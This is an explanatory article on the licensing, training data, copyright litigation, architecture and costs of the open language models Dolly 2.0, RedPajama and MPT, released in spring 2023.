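# Commercially licensed open language models of spring 2023: Dolly 2.0, RedPajama and MPT

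## Why businesses could not use LLaMA

Dolly 2.0, RedPajama and MPT are language models and training data that three American companies released between April and June 2023 for anyone to use, including businesses. Databricks, a data software company, made Dolly 2.0. Together, an AI cloud start-up, led the work on the RedPajama dataset. MosaicML, which sold tools for training models, made MPT-7B and MPT-30B, and Databricks then bought MosaicML for about $1.3 billion. These releases stood out mainly for their licences. In February 2023 Meta had released LLaMA, a family of models that came close to the best of the time, but allowed only research use. The same limit applied to every chatbot that other groups built on LLaMA.

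### Weights, training and instructions

A language model continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Databricks demonstrated an early model with the request "I'm selling my Nikon D-750, write a short blurb for my ad." The model receives this as perhaps fifteen to twenty tokens, since a rarer word like "blurb" may split in two. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the text, and repeats.

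The computation uses the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The model in the camera example has about six billion weights, also called parameters. Anyone with the weights file can run and alter the model without asking its maker. A model has open weights if anyone may download that file, whether or not the maker also publishes the training data and code.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text so that it gets better at predicting the next token. For the largest LLaMA, this took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips and used 1.4 trillion tokens, according to Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to do what a user asks. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Hello Dolly*,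 gave the camera request to a base model. The output read like the middle of a forum thread, with a claim that the camera was in mint condition and a request for someone to confirm that an offer was a scam.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In instruction tuning, that dataset consists of requests paired with good answers. After instruction tuning, the same model answered the camera request with an actual advertisement that listed the sensor and the video format. It was still weak. When asked for five science fiction books, it listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

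Pretraining cost far more than instruction tuning. Pretraining a good base model took weeks on hundreds or thousands of chips, while instruction tuning a small one took hours on a single machine. A small team in early 2023 would therefore start from someone else's base model, whose license terms determined what the team could do with the result.

### LLaMA's licence and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics chip, which made it attractive to anyone without a data centre. But Meta offered the weights only under a non-commercial licence, and only to applicants it approved case by case from academia, government, civil society and industry research laboratories (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

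Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let users copy, share and adapt the software "solely for your non-commercial research purposes", and users could not transfer this permission to anyone else. Another clause prohibited using the software, derivative works or "any data produced by the Software" for "any commercial or production purposes". A company therefore could not run LLaMA in a product, sell access to a fine-tuned version, or use LLaMA to write training examples for a commercial model.

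Meta kept control of the LLaMA weights for about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of them on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson said in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. Two US senators asked Meta for an explanation in June. In a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, dated 20 March, Meta (2023) said it owned copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to a whole network of 403 repositories.

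The leak gave more people access to the weights but no new permission to use them. Meta's licence was personal, so a researcher who shared the file could not transfer the licence. A company that downloaded the weights from the torrent could either accept Meta's terms, which ruled out business use, or use the weights without a licence and, in Meta's view, infringe its rights.

It is uncertain whether Meta's view would hold up in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright largely does not cover model weights, which a court could treat as purely functional, and that a developer's terms can bind only people who dealt with the developer. Meta's licence purports to bind anyone who uses the software, but people who got the weights by torrent had never clicked "I Accept". Henderson and Lemley also found that no developer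 had yet sought damages or an injunction over such terms. Their argument concerns American law. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that in the EU, the *sui generis* database right, which protects investment in a database, might cover weights where copyright does not. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reported that there was still no settled precedent on copyright in weights.

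So the prohibition may have been weaker than it looked. But a business that relied on this in spring 2023 would have risked its product on an argument that no court had heard and that Meta would have opposed.

### Alpaca and OpenAI's terms

A different base model would have solved only part of the problem, because instruction data had restrictions of its own. Alpaca, which a Stanford group released on 13 March 2023, made this clear. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 requests and answers that people had written. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold access to, and had it generate about 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the generated data, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

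Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This is thin evidence of equal ability because the developers were the judges and the test covered only single requests. The group also warned that the evaluation might be too small and too narrow.

Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca and gave three reasons. They had built it on LLaMA, so it inherited LLaMA's non-commercial licence. Their instruction data came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI did not let customers use its output to develop competing models. Finally, the team had not designed adequate safety measures for general use.

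OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), in the version dated 14 March, gave customers whatever rights the company had in the output and let them use it commercially, including by selling it. However, the terms forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A customer could therefore publish a book of the model's answers but could not train a rival chatbot on them. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* for business customers, in a copy from June 2025, still included the ban but allowed for a "Permitted Exception".

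The legal force of OpenAI's terms of service is also doubtful. By Henderson and Lemley's reasoning, the terms do not bind a third party who only downloaded the Alpaca examples and never agreed to them. But Stanford had released the dataset under a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, so a company that wanted to use it would have had to argue that neither restriction applied.

Databricks had this problem with the first Dolly, which it published in late March 2023. Conover and colleagues avoided LLaMA. They took GPT-J, a two-year-old open model with 6 billion parameters from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and instruction-tuned it on the Alpaca data. The answers about the camera and the science fiction books came from this model. Their post reported 30 minutes of training on one machine. Ali Ghodsi, the company's chief executive, told VentureBeat (2023) that training took three hours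 and cost "30 bucks".

Would-be users mostly wanted to know whether they could use Dolly commercially. Databricks answered "probably not!" in *Free Dolly* (2023), because the Alpaca data was subject to OpenAI's terms. The company said three other chatbots, Koala, GPT4All and Vicuna, had the same problem. Ghodsi told VentureBeat that "the whole community has been tiptoeing around this".

### A test with three links

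A company's right to use an instruction-tuned model depends on the base weights, the pretraining data and the instruction data. A restriction on any one of these can block commercial use.

Base weights and instruction data usually come with a licence or contract that a company can read. With pretraining data, the company may instead face claims from the people who wrote the text, most of whom never licensed it to anyone. Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available data and described it as compatible with open-sourcing. They kept only code from projects under the Apache, BSD and MIT licences. But 4.5 percent of their mixture was books, and part of that came from Books3, which contains many books still in copyright.

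In June 2025 an American court granted Meta partial summary judgment against thirteen authors who had sued over the training of Llama. The court found Meta's use of their books "highly transformative" (Sookman, 2025). The ruling decided only those thirteen authors' claims, and it came too late for anyone to rely on in spring 2023, when it was uncertain whether training on such books was lawful. The same uncertainty applied to GPT-J, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, the larger collection that contains Books3.

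| Model | Base weights | Pretraining data | Instruction data | Open to business use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | No: Meta's non-commercial licence | Uncertain: includes Books3 | None | No |
| Alpaca | No: LLaMA's licence carries over | Uncertain: same as LLaMA | No: OpenAI's terms, plus CC BY-NC 4.0 | No |
| First Dolly | Yes: GPT-J, an open model | Uncertain: the Pile includes Books3 | No: the Alpaca data | No |

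Dolly needed only one new dataset to be usable commercially, and Databricks wrote it for Dolly 2.0. The company Together started RedPajama to produce open pretraining data, and MosaicML pretrained new base weights for MPT.

### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences. A company may put the material in a product, change it, sell it, and keep its changes private. The core condition of MIT is that the company keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Companies do not always comply; Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes how Rakuten built a product on an MIT-licensed DeepSeek model and deleted the licence file. Apache 2.0 also requires the company to mark the files it has changed, and gives it a licence to the contributors' relevant patents.

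The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences offer no protection if a rights holder sues, and they typically disclaim all liability. By contrast, many sellers of closed models promise to cover customers who are sued, as the law firm Reed Smith points out.

CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA come from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes licences mainly for texts, pictures and data. BY means that users must give credit. SA, or share-alike, means that anyone who publishes an adapted version must put it under the same terms. Under CC BY-SA, a company may use a dataset in its business but cannot publish an adapted version under a closed licence. NC means non-commercial, so under CC BY-NC-SA the company may study and adapt the material but not use it commercially. Stanford's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, also bars commercial use but has no share-alike condition.

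Apache 2.0 and MIT were written for software, and TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes them as a poor fit for AI models, because they grant rights in a copyrightable work and model weights may not be one. This matters less for permissive licences than it did for LLaMA. If the maker of an Apache-licensed model turns out to have no copyright in the weights, a company using them loses nothing, because it did not need the permission. The company can use the weights either way, and that certainty is a large part of a permissive licence's value to a business. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, still treats the licence as the first legal question about an open-weight model for many organizations.

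### The releases in order

Databricks, Together and MosaicML were part of a wider movement. In the same months, EleutherAI released Pythia, the chip maker Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, Stability AI released StableLM, Berkeley researchers released OpenLLaMA, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon. Databricks built Dolly 2.0 on Pythia, and Willison (2023) noted on 3 May that OpenLLaMA was the first openly licensed model he had seen trained on RedPajama. Meta changed course in July, when it released Llama 2 under a custom licence that allows commercial use on certain conditions (Mintlify, *Llama 2 Community License*).

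| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA for approved researchers |
| 3 March | A torrent of the LLaMA weights appears on 4chan |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers publish Alpaca |
| 20 March | Meta sends GitHub a takedown notice |
| 24 March | Databricks publishes the first Dolly |
| 12 April | Databricks releases Dolly 2.0 |
| 17 April | Together and its partners release the RedPajama dataset |
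| 5 May | MosaicML releases MPT-7B |
| 22 June | MosaicML releases MPT-30B |
| 26 June | Databricks announces that it will buy MosaicML |
| 18 July | Meta releases Llama 2 |

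## Data for commercial models: Dolly 2.0 and RedPajama

To replace the Alpaca data, Databricks needed thousands of requests and answers that no OpenAI model had written, so it asked its own staff to write them.

### Fifteen thousand records written by employees

In March and April 2023, Databricks ran a contest among its more than 5,000 employees. According to *Free Dolly*, the contest had a nightly leaderboard and a prize for the top 20 contributors. Employees submitted more than 15,000 entries within a week, and Databricks then closed the contest because it was worried about lost working time.

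The contest had seven kinds of task, which Databricks took from OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-tuned model. The tasks were open questions, questions to answer from a given passage, extracting facts from a text, summarizing, brainstorming, classification and creative writing. Databricks told employees not to take anything from the web except Wikipedia, which supplied the passages for tasks like summarizing. It also told them not to use generative AI, since that would have raised the same problem with OpenAI's terms.

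The result, databricks-dolly-15k, has 15,011 records, less than a third as many as the Alpaca data, though its answers are about 40 percent longer on average. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* warns of typos and factual errors and notes that the interests of the company's employees do not represent those of the general population. It says the data contains no intellectual property "to our knowledge".

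Databricks then fine-tuned Pythia-12B, a base model from EleutherAI, on these records. It also made versions from the Pythia models with 6.9 and 2.8 billion parameters. It released the weights under the MIT licence and the dataset under CC BY-SA. The model card calls the dataset's licence permissive, but CC BY-SA is a share-alike licence. Wikipedia's text is also under a share-alike licence, so Databricks could hardly have chosen looser terms for the passages it had copied. By putting the weights under MIT, Databricks implied that a model trained on the records is not an adapted version of them.

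### What the benchmarks measured

Databricks compared its models on seven tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense. The last row below is the geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven scores.

| Test | Pythia-12B (base model) | Dolly 2.0 (12B) | First Dolly (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.364 | 0.408 | 0.410 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.627 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.346 | 0.388 | 0.385 |
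| HellaSwag | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| WinoGrande | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.643 |
| PIQA | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| BoolQ | 0.673 | 0.568 | 0.688 |
| Geometric mean | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.583 |

By this measure, training on the employees' data helped very little. Dolly 2.0 scored only 0.008 above its base model and lower than the first Dolly, which had half as many parameters. However, the whole gap between the two Dollys comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Fine-tuning lowered the base model's BoolQ score from 0.673 to 0.568, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On the other six tests, the two Dollys tied at 0.568, while the base model scored 0.543. Databricks suspected that the make-up and size of the instruction data explained such results, but said this needed further study.

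The tests are also a poor measure of instruction following. The testing software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model never has to write a reply. A base model that continues every request as if it were the start of a forum thread can therefore score almost as well as one that does what the user asks. Databricks reported that Dolly 2.0, unlike Pythia, followed instructions surprisingly well. It also listed many weaknesses, including programming, arithmetic, dates and humour, and found that Dolly 2.0 had lost the original model's ability to write a well-formatted letter.

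In June 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested the dataset independently in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on twelve instruction datasets, one at a time. They gave each model 805 open-ended requests and had GPT-4 judge its answers against those of text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model behind the Alpaca data. The model trained on the Dolly records won 13.7 percent of the comparisons, and the one trained on Alpaca's won 21.9 percent. Human authorship does not explain Dolly's low score, because the model trained on Open Assistant, another dataset people had written from scratch, won 58.1 percent.

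GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. Wang and colleagues found that it favoured long and varied answers, and the answers in the Open Assistant data are more than twice as long as Dolly's. But length cannot fully explain the scores, because Alpaca scored higher than Dolly even though its answers are shorter. When Wang and colleagues averaged the GPT-4 score with five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding, Dolly scored slightly higher than Alpaca, at 30.5 against 29.0.

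The base model probably limited Dolly 2.0 more than the instruction data did. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia and LLaMA models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of instruction datasets. The LLaMA model beat text-davinci-003 in 48.6 percent of comparisons, and the Pythia model beat it in 23.5 percent. LLaMA was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Businesses could use Pythia but not LLaMA. An openly licensed base model as good as LLaMA would need a comparable amount of text.

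### Rebuilding LLaMA's training data

Five days after Dolly 2.0 came out, Together released the RedPajama pretraining data, a download of about 3 terabytes, along with the code for preparing it. This was the first stage of a planned open reproduction of LLaMA, with base models and then instruction data to follow. Together's partners included Ontocord.ai, ETH Zurich and two Stanford groups.

Touvron and colleagues described each of LLaMA's seven data sources in about a paragraph. Together followed these descriptions and tuned its filters to get roughly as many tokens from each source as LLaMA had.

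| Slice | Content | RedPajama (billion tokens) | LLaMA, estimated (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl | Web pages | 878 | 850 |
| C4 | An older, cleaned set of web pages | 175 | 200 |
| GitHub | Program code | 59 | 100 |
| ArXiv | Scientific papers | 28 | 33 |
| Books | Project Gutenberg and Books3 | 26 | 28 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 24 | 26 |
| StackExchange | Questions and answers | 20 | 27 |
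| Total | | 1,210 | 1,260 |

Each figure in the LLaMA column is a source's share of the 1.4 trillion training tokens divided by the number of times training went through that source, both as reported by Touvron and colleagues. Books made up 4.5 percent of the training tokens, or 63 billion, and training went through them about 2.2 times, which gives 28 billion. The largest gap is in code, but LLaMA's training used only about two thirds of the available code, or 63 billion tokens, and RedPajama holds nearly that much.

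CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, needed the most filtering. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe how they removed duplicates, then used a small language model trained on Wikipedia to measure how predictable each page was and threw out the least predictable group. Next they trained a simple classifier on 300,000 pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. They used it to score every remaining page and dropped those below 0.25, a threshold they chose because it left about as much text as LLaMA had.

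The other slices took less work. For GitHub, the team applied the same licence filter as Meta and removed files that looked machine-generated, such as those with lines of more than 1,000 characters. They stripped bibliographies and comments from the scientific papers, removed near-duplicate books, and took posts from the 28 largest StackExchange sites, ordering the answers by score. They used ready-made versions of C4 and Wikipedia.

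### How close the copy came

RedPajama only approximated LLaMA's training data. Touvron and colleagues had not said which CommonCrawl snapshots they used, how they built their classifier or how they recognized low-quality code, so Weber and colleagues had to make their own choices. They also departed from the known dates of LLaMA's snapshots. LLaMA's five dated from 2017 to 2020, while RedPajama's ran from 2019 to 2023, so at least three of the five had to be different.

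To find out how much this mattered, Together and its partners trained the RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The larger model was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, the same number as LLaMA-7B. On HELM, a set of 16 tests from Stanford, it averaged 0.431 against LLaMA-7B's 0.472. Weber and colleagues attribute the shortfall to tests that compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. The scores they report largely support this. The gap averages about 0.10 on those four tests and about 0.02 on the twelve where the model writes its answer.

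On a second set of eight tests, LLaMA and RedPajama-INCITE tied at 0.688. The tie depends on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where LLaMA scored an oddly low 0.525 against 0.692 for RedPajama-INCITE. LLaMA was ahead on six of the other seven tests, including the harder version of the science questions.

An instruction-tuned version of RedPajama-INCITE scored 0.492 on HELM, beating LLaMA-7B. But LLaMA-7B had no instruction tuning, and it is slightly ahead without two tests of ranking search results.

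The data may explain only part of the remaining gap. Summit's chips were older than those Meta had used and did not support the number format that modern training relies on. The team therefore used an older format and had to change the weights in smaller steps, which may have slowed learning. Weber and colleagues believe that both the hardware and the differences in the data played a part, but a single training run cannot separate their effects. RedPajama was still good enough for others to use in training their own models, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Salesforce's XGen and Snowflake's Arctic.

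### Pirated books in the open dataset

RedPajama's books slice included out-of-copyright works from Project Gutenberg and Books3, a collection also used to train LLaMA. Together's announcement called the slice "a corpus of open books". According to Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, Books3 came from Bibliotik, a site that distributed pirated e-books. The firm represents authors whose books are in the collection. In October 2023 the hosting site Hugging Face removed Books3 over reported copyright infringement. Weber and colleagues write that they also removed it from RedPajama "due to copyright issues".

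By then MosaicML had trained its MPT models on RedPajama's books slice. On 8 March 2024 a group of authors sued MosaicML and its new owner, Databricks, in a federal court in California. The case is now called *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. Its five named plaintiffs, who include the novelists Stewart O'Nan and Rebecca Makkai, want to represent all the authors affected. They started from what MosaicML had published about its data. Its post on MPT-7B mentioned RedPajama, and a table for MPT-30B listed the books slice by name.

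The authors had more trouble with DBRX, a later Databricks model whose training data the company has not publicly identified. In August 2025, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the claims about DBRX as "far too generalized" but left those about MPT in place, as Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025) reported. MosaicML was thus easier to sue because it had been open about its data. Databricks' silence protected it only until January 2026, when Breyer allowed the authors to add DBRX again after they obtained new evidence during the case.

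Databricks and MosaicML asked Judge Breyer to dismiss the new claims. They argued that the authors accused them only of copying books during DBRX's early development, not for its actual training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Breyer refused on 21 April 2026, writing that "Defendants may ultimately prevail on this issue" but that the allegations were sufficient for now (Hershberger (2026), in *Authors' Copyright Suit Against Databricks Will Continue*).

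In May the two companies admitted most of the facts about MPT in Databricks' *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), including that MosaicML downloaded both Books3 and the RedPajama books slice. It trained MPT-7B and MPT-30B on the RedPajama slice and fine-tuned a story-writing model on fiction from Books3. The companies did not ask the authors for permission or pay them, and say they did not need to because this was fair use.

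### The dispute over fair use

American law allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose, and this counts in its favour. Databricks relies mainly on purpose and market effect.

The authors argue that a new purpose cannot excuse a company that did not license or lawfully acquire each copy in its training data. They also want the court to count the harm from competing works that people might write with the model and sell. This account of their motion comes from an opponent, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group that filed a brief for the companies together with the industry group Chamber of Progress.

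The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that the first argument would add a requirement that copyright law does not contain. It says that if the final use is transformative, downloading a copy for that use is also transformative, even if the source is unauthorized. It answers the second argument by saying that copyright protects authors against infringement, not against competition from new works that copy nothing, and that any change to this is up to Congress.

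Two June 2025 rulings from the same federal district favour the companies on training. Judge William Alsup found Anthropic's training on books "exceedingly transformative" two days before Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta (White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*). Neither decision binds Breyer. Alsup also doubted that copies from pirate sites could ever be fair use, and left Anthropic to face trial over the pirated library it had kept. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge has since given final approval (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). The authors' complaint about the downloads is therefore probably stronger than their complaint about training. But MosaicML, like Meta, used the books for training, so its position is better than Anthropic's if Breyer judges the download by its purpose.

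Evidence about the market could still change the outcome, since both judges said a different economic record might have mattered. In a separate case, OpenAI has asked a court to strike a paper on how AI-written text might dilute the market for books, and the authors' lawyers have filed a notice about it with Breyer. An appeals court in another part of the country recently ruled against a legal research start-up that had used a competitor's material. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted, and its rulings do not bind courts in California.

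Both sides have asked Breyer to decide the case without a trial, and there is no trial date. The judge moved the hearing on those requests from 30 October to 18 December 2026, by video only and without giving a reason, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). The hearing will also cover requests to exclude two witnesses and nine requests to file outside briefs.

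### What a permissive licence cannot cover

A licence grants only the rights its issuer holds. EleutherAI could let businesses use Pythia, and Databricks could do the same with Dolly 2.0, but neither could give permission on behalf of a novelist whose book was in the training text. Dolly 2.0 has this weakness despite its carefully written instruction data, because it is built on Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes the Books3 collection of books.

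The risk to a business depends on what it does with the release. A company that downloaded the original RedPajama to train its own model made its own copy of the books, just as MosaicML did. A company that only downloads finished weights never handles the book files, so its exposure depends on whether the weights themselves contain copies of protected text. The authors' lawyers say they do, and describe training as extracting the books' expression and storing it in the weights. The authors seek nothing from companies that merely use MPT, but they ask the court to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of works made in violation of their rights. If Breyer applied that to the models, Databricks could stop distributing them but could not recall the copies that others already have.

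Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. MosaicML, for example, obtained RedPajama in April 2023, the month of its release and before Books3 was removed.

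## MPT-7B, MPT-30B and the sale of MosaicML

MosaicML released MPT-7B on 5 May 2023, less than three weeks after the RedPajama data came out. The model has 6.7 billion parameters. MosaicML trained it on 1 trillion tokens, as many as Meta had used for LLaMA-7B, and licensed the weights under Apache 2.0.

### The training data

MosaicML drew on ten sources. The figures below come from its *MPT-7B* model card, except those in the last column, which are the tokens used divided by the tokens available.

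| Source | Available (billion tokens) | Used (billion tokens) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, English web pages | 418 | 330 | 0.8 |
| C4, older web pages | 100 | 299 | 3.0 |
| RedPajama, CommonCrawl | 878 | 100 | 0.1 |
| The Stack, program code | 464 | 100 | 0.2 |
| RedPajama, English Wikipedia | 5 | 40 | 8.2 |
| The Stack, Markdown documents | 107 | 35 | 0.3 |
| S2ORC, academic papers | 49 | 33 | 0.7 |
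| RedPajama, books | 26 | 30 | 1.2 |
| RedPajama, arXiv | 28 | 19 | 0.7 |
| RedPajama, StackExchange | 21 | 14 | 0.7 |

About 73 percent of the training text was web pages, and about a fifth of the total came from RedPajama.

The training mix was partly guesswork. Jonathan Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, said in Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity* that C4 did better in the company's tests than the newer mC4, and that nobody there knew why. C4's crude filters had thrown out, for example, anything with a curly bracket or the word "JavaScript". Frankle concluded that "we know nothing about data". MosaicML settled for a mix that did at least as well as mC4 alone, then added code, papers and Wikipedia because people would use the model for many things.

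The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule for spending a training budget efficiently, suggests about 140 billion tokens of text for a model the size of MPT-7B. MosaicML deliberately used seven times as many. It could have got a better model for the same money by training a larger one on less text, but a larger model costs more to run, and MosaicML wanted people to be able to run MPT-7B at home.

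### How ALiBi handles long texts

MPT-7B differs from LLaMA in how it accounts for word order. To predict the next token, a language model weights the preceding tokens in a step called attention. It computes a query for the current token and a key for each token so far, then multiplies the query by each key to get a score for that token. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

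These scores do not depend on the distance between tokens, so most models add information about each token's position. This approach can fail on texts longer than those in training. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained a model with the original type of position code on 512 tokens at a time. Its predictions stopped improving after about 20 extra tokens and began to get worse after 50.

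Their alternative, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), drops the position codes and subtracts a penalty from each score:

softmax(qᵢKᵀ + m · [−(i−1), …, −2, −1, 0])

Here qᵢ is the query for token i, K holds the keys of tokens 1 to i, and m is a slope the developer fixes before training. The penalty is 0 for the current token, m for the one before it, 2m for the one before that, and so on.

A model runs many attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own slope. With n heads, the first slope is 2^(−8/n), and each later slope is the previous one multiplied by that same number. For the 32 heads in MPT-7B, the slopes run from 0.84 down to 1/256. A token 100 places back loses 84 points in the steepest head, which leaves it with almost no weight, and 0.39 points in the shallowest, which cuts its weight by about a third relative to the current token.

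Because the penalty is linear, the model can apply it to text of any length. Press and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with ALiBi on 1,024 tokens at a time. It predicted texts of 2,048 tokens as well as a model that used position codes and was trained on the full 2,048, and it trained 11 percent faster. Performance peaked at about twice the training length.

MPT-7B-StoryWriter, MosaicML's version for fiction, could take in 84,000 tokens when other open models stopped at about 4,000. Most of this capacity came from fine-tuning on excerpts of 65,000 tokens, and ALiBi provided the rest. MosaicML gave StoryWriter the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, about 68,000 tokens, and had it write an epilogue. This showed that the model could run on a text of that length, but a sample epilogue is little evidence of how much of the novel the model used.

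### What $200,000 paid for

MosaicML put the cost of MPT-7B at about $200,000. The release post, Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, bases this on 440 A100 chips running for 9.5 days at $2 per chip per hour.

440 × 9.5 × 24 = 100,320 GPU-hours, and 100,320 × $2 = $200,640

The $2 was MosaicML's own price for reserved chips. The sum covers the final training run but not salaries or earlier experiments. Abhinav Venigalla, who led the run, told Latent Space that the work had taken six to twelve months, and Frankle joked that he had tried to use all the chips for testing data.

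MPT-7B's training run does not seem to have been unusually efficient. Later that year, Meta used 184,320 GPU-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). That is about 92,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, slightly fewer than MosaicML needed.

MosaicML could more plausibly claim that the run needed no staff on call. Venigalla estimates that a chip fails about once per thousand days of use. The MPT-7B run used 4,180 chip-days and had four hardware failures. Each time, MosaicML's software stopped the job, isolated the broken machine and restarted from a saved copy. For a customer without an experienced engineering team, this automatic recovery probably mattered more than a few percent of chip time.

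### One base model, four sets of terms

MosaicML released MPT-7B with three fine-tuned versions, whose licences depended on the data it had used for each.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Licence | Business use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | None | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| StoryWriter | Fiction from Books3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Instruct | Dolly 2.0's records and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Yes, share-alike |
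| Chat | ShareGPT, HC3, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and Anthropic's data | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No |

The Chat version had the same problem as the first Dolly. Besides Alpaca, its training data included ShareGPT, which consists of ChatGPT conversations that users shared, and HC3, which includes ChatGPT's answers.

In *How was fine-tuning done?*, a user named RonanMcGovern asked MosaicML why it had not used the Instruct data for the chatbot too. An employee replied that the company had built Instruct for commercial use, while Chat was meant to be "the highest quality model we can build regardless of license". MosaicML evidently thought the best chat data was not licensed for commercial use.

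MosaicML applied the share-alike condition on the Dolly records to MPT-7B-Instruct's weights, which Databricks had not done with Dolly 2.0. MosaicML later became less strict, and its page for the larger model's Instruct version, *mpt-30b-instruct*, now lists Apache 2.0.

StoryWriter's licence was the most contested. After someone objected to the use of Books3, MosaicML changed the terms for a couple of hours, then went back to Apache 2.0. Frankle told Latent Space that the team had overlooked the Hollywood writers' strike, which began just as the team released a model for writing fiction. On copyright, Frankle advised companies to ask their own lawyers rather than rely on MosaicML's.

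### MPT-30B

MosaicML released MPT-30B on 22 June, also under Apache 2.0. It first trained the model on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of about 2,000, then on another 50 billion in sequences of about 8,000, so that the model could handle longer documents. Databricks' *MPT-30B*, the release post, estimates the training compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 30 billion × 1.05 trillion = 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP

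By the same rule, LLaMA-30B took 2.73 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.44 times as much, and Falcon-40B took 2.40 × 10²³.

The post also allows a rough estimate of the cost. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second, and MosaicML reported using just over 46 percent of that. At this rate the first trillion tokens would take about 350,000 GPU-hours and cost about $870,000 at the company's June price of $2.50 an hour. MosaicML finished the run on 256 of Nvidia's new H100 chips. Each did 2.44 times the work of an A100 at twice the price, which made training about 18 percent cheaper.

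MosaicML chose MPT-30B's size so that the model would fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 60 gigabytes, and the larger A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At that precision, Falcon-40B's weights alone would fill all 80, so a company needed at least two chips to run it.

### Test results

In the first comparison, which MosaicML ran itself, MPT-7B and LLaMA-7B each scored highest on 6 of 12 tasks, and MosaicML announced that its model matched LLaMA's quality. The company used the same software and settings for both models, but one of the tasks was a set of *Jeopardy* questions that it had put together.

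MosaicML reported that MPT-30B beat the original GPT-3, by then three years old, on 6 of 9 measures with 17 percent of the parameters and 60 percent of the compute. It copied GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper, so the test conditions may have differed. MosaicML also found MPT-30B slightly weaker than LLaMA-30B on text, which it attributed to LLaMA's larger training budget, and much better at programming, which it attributed to the amount of code in MPT-30B's training data.

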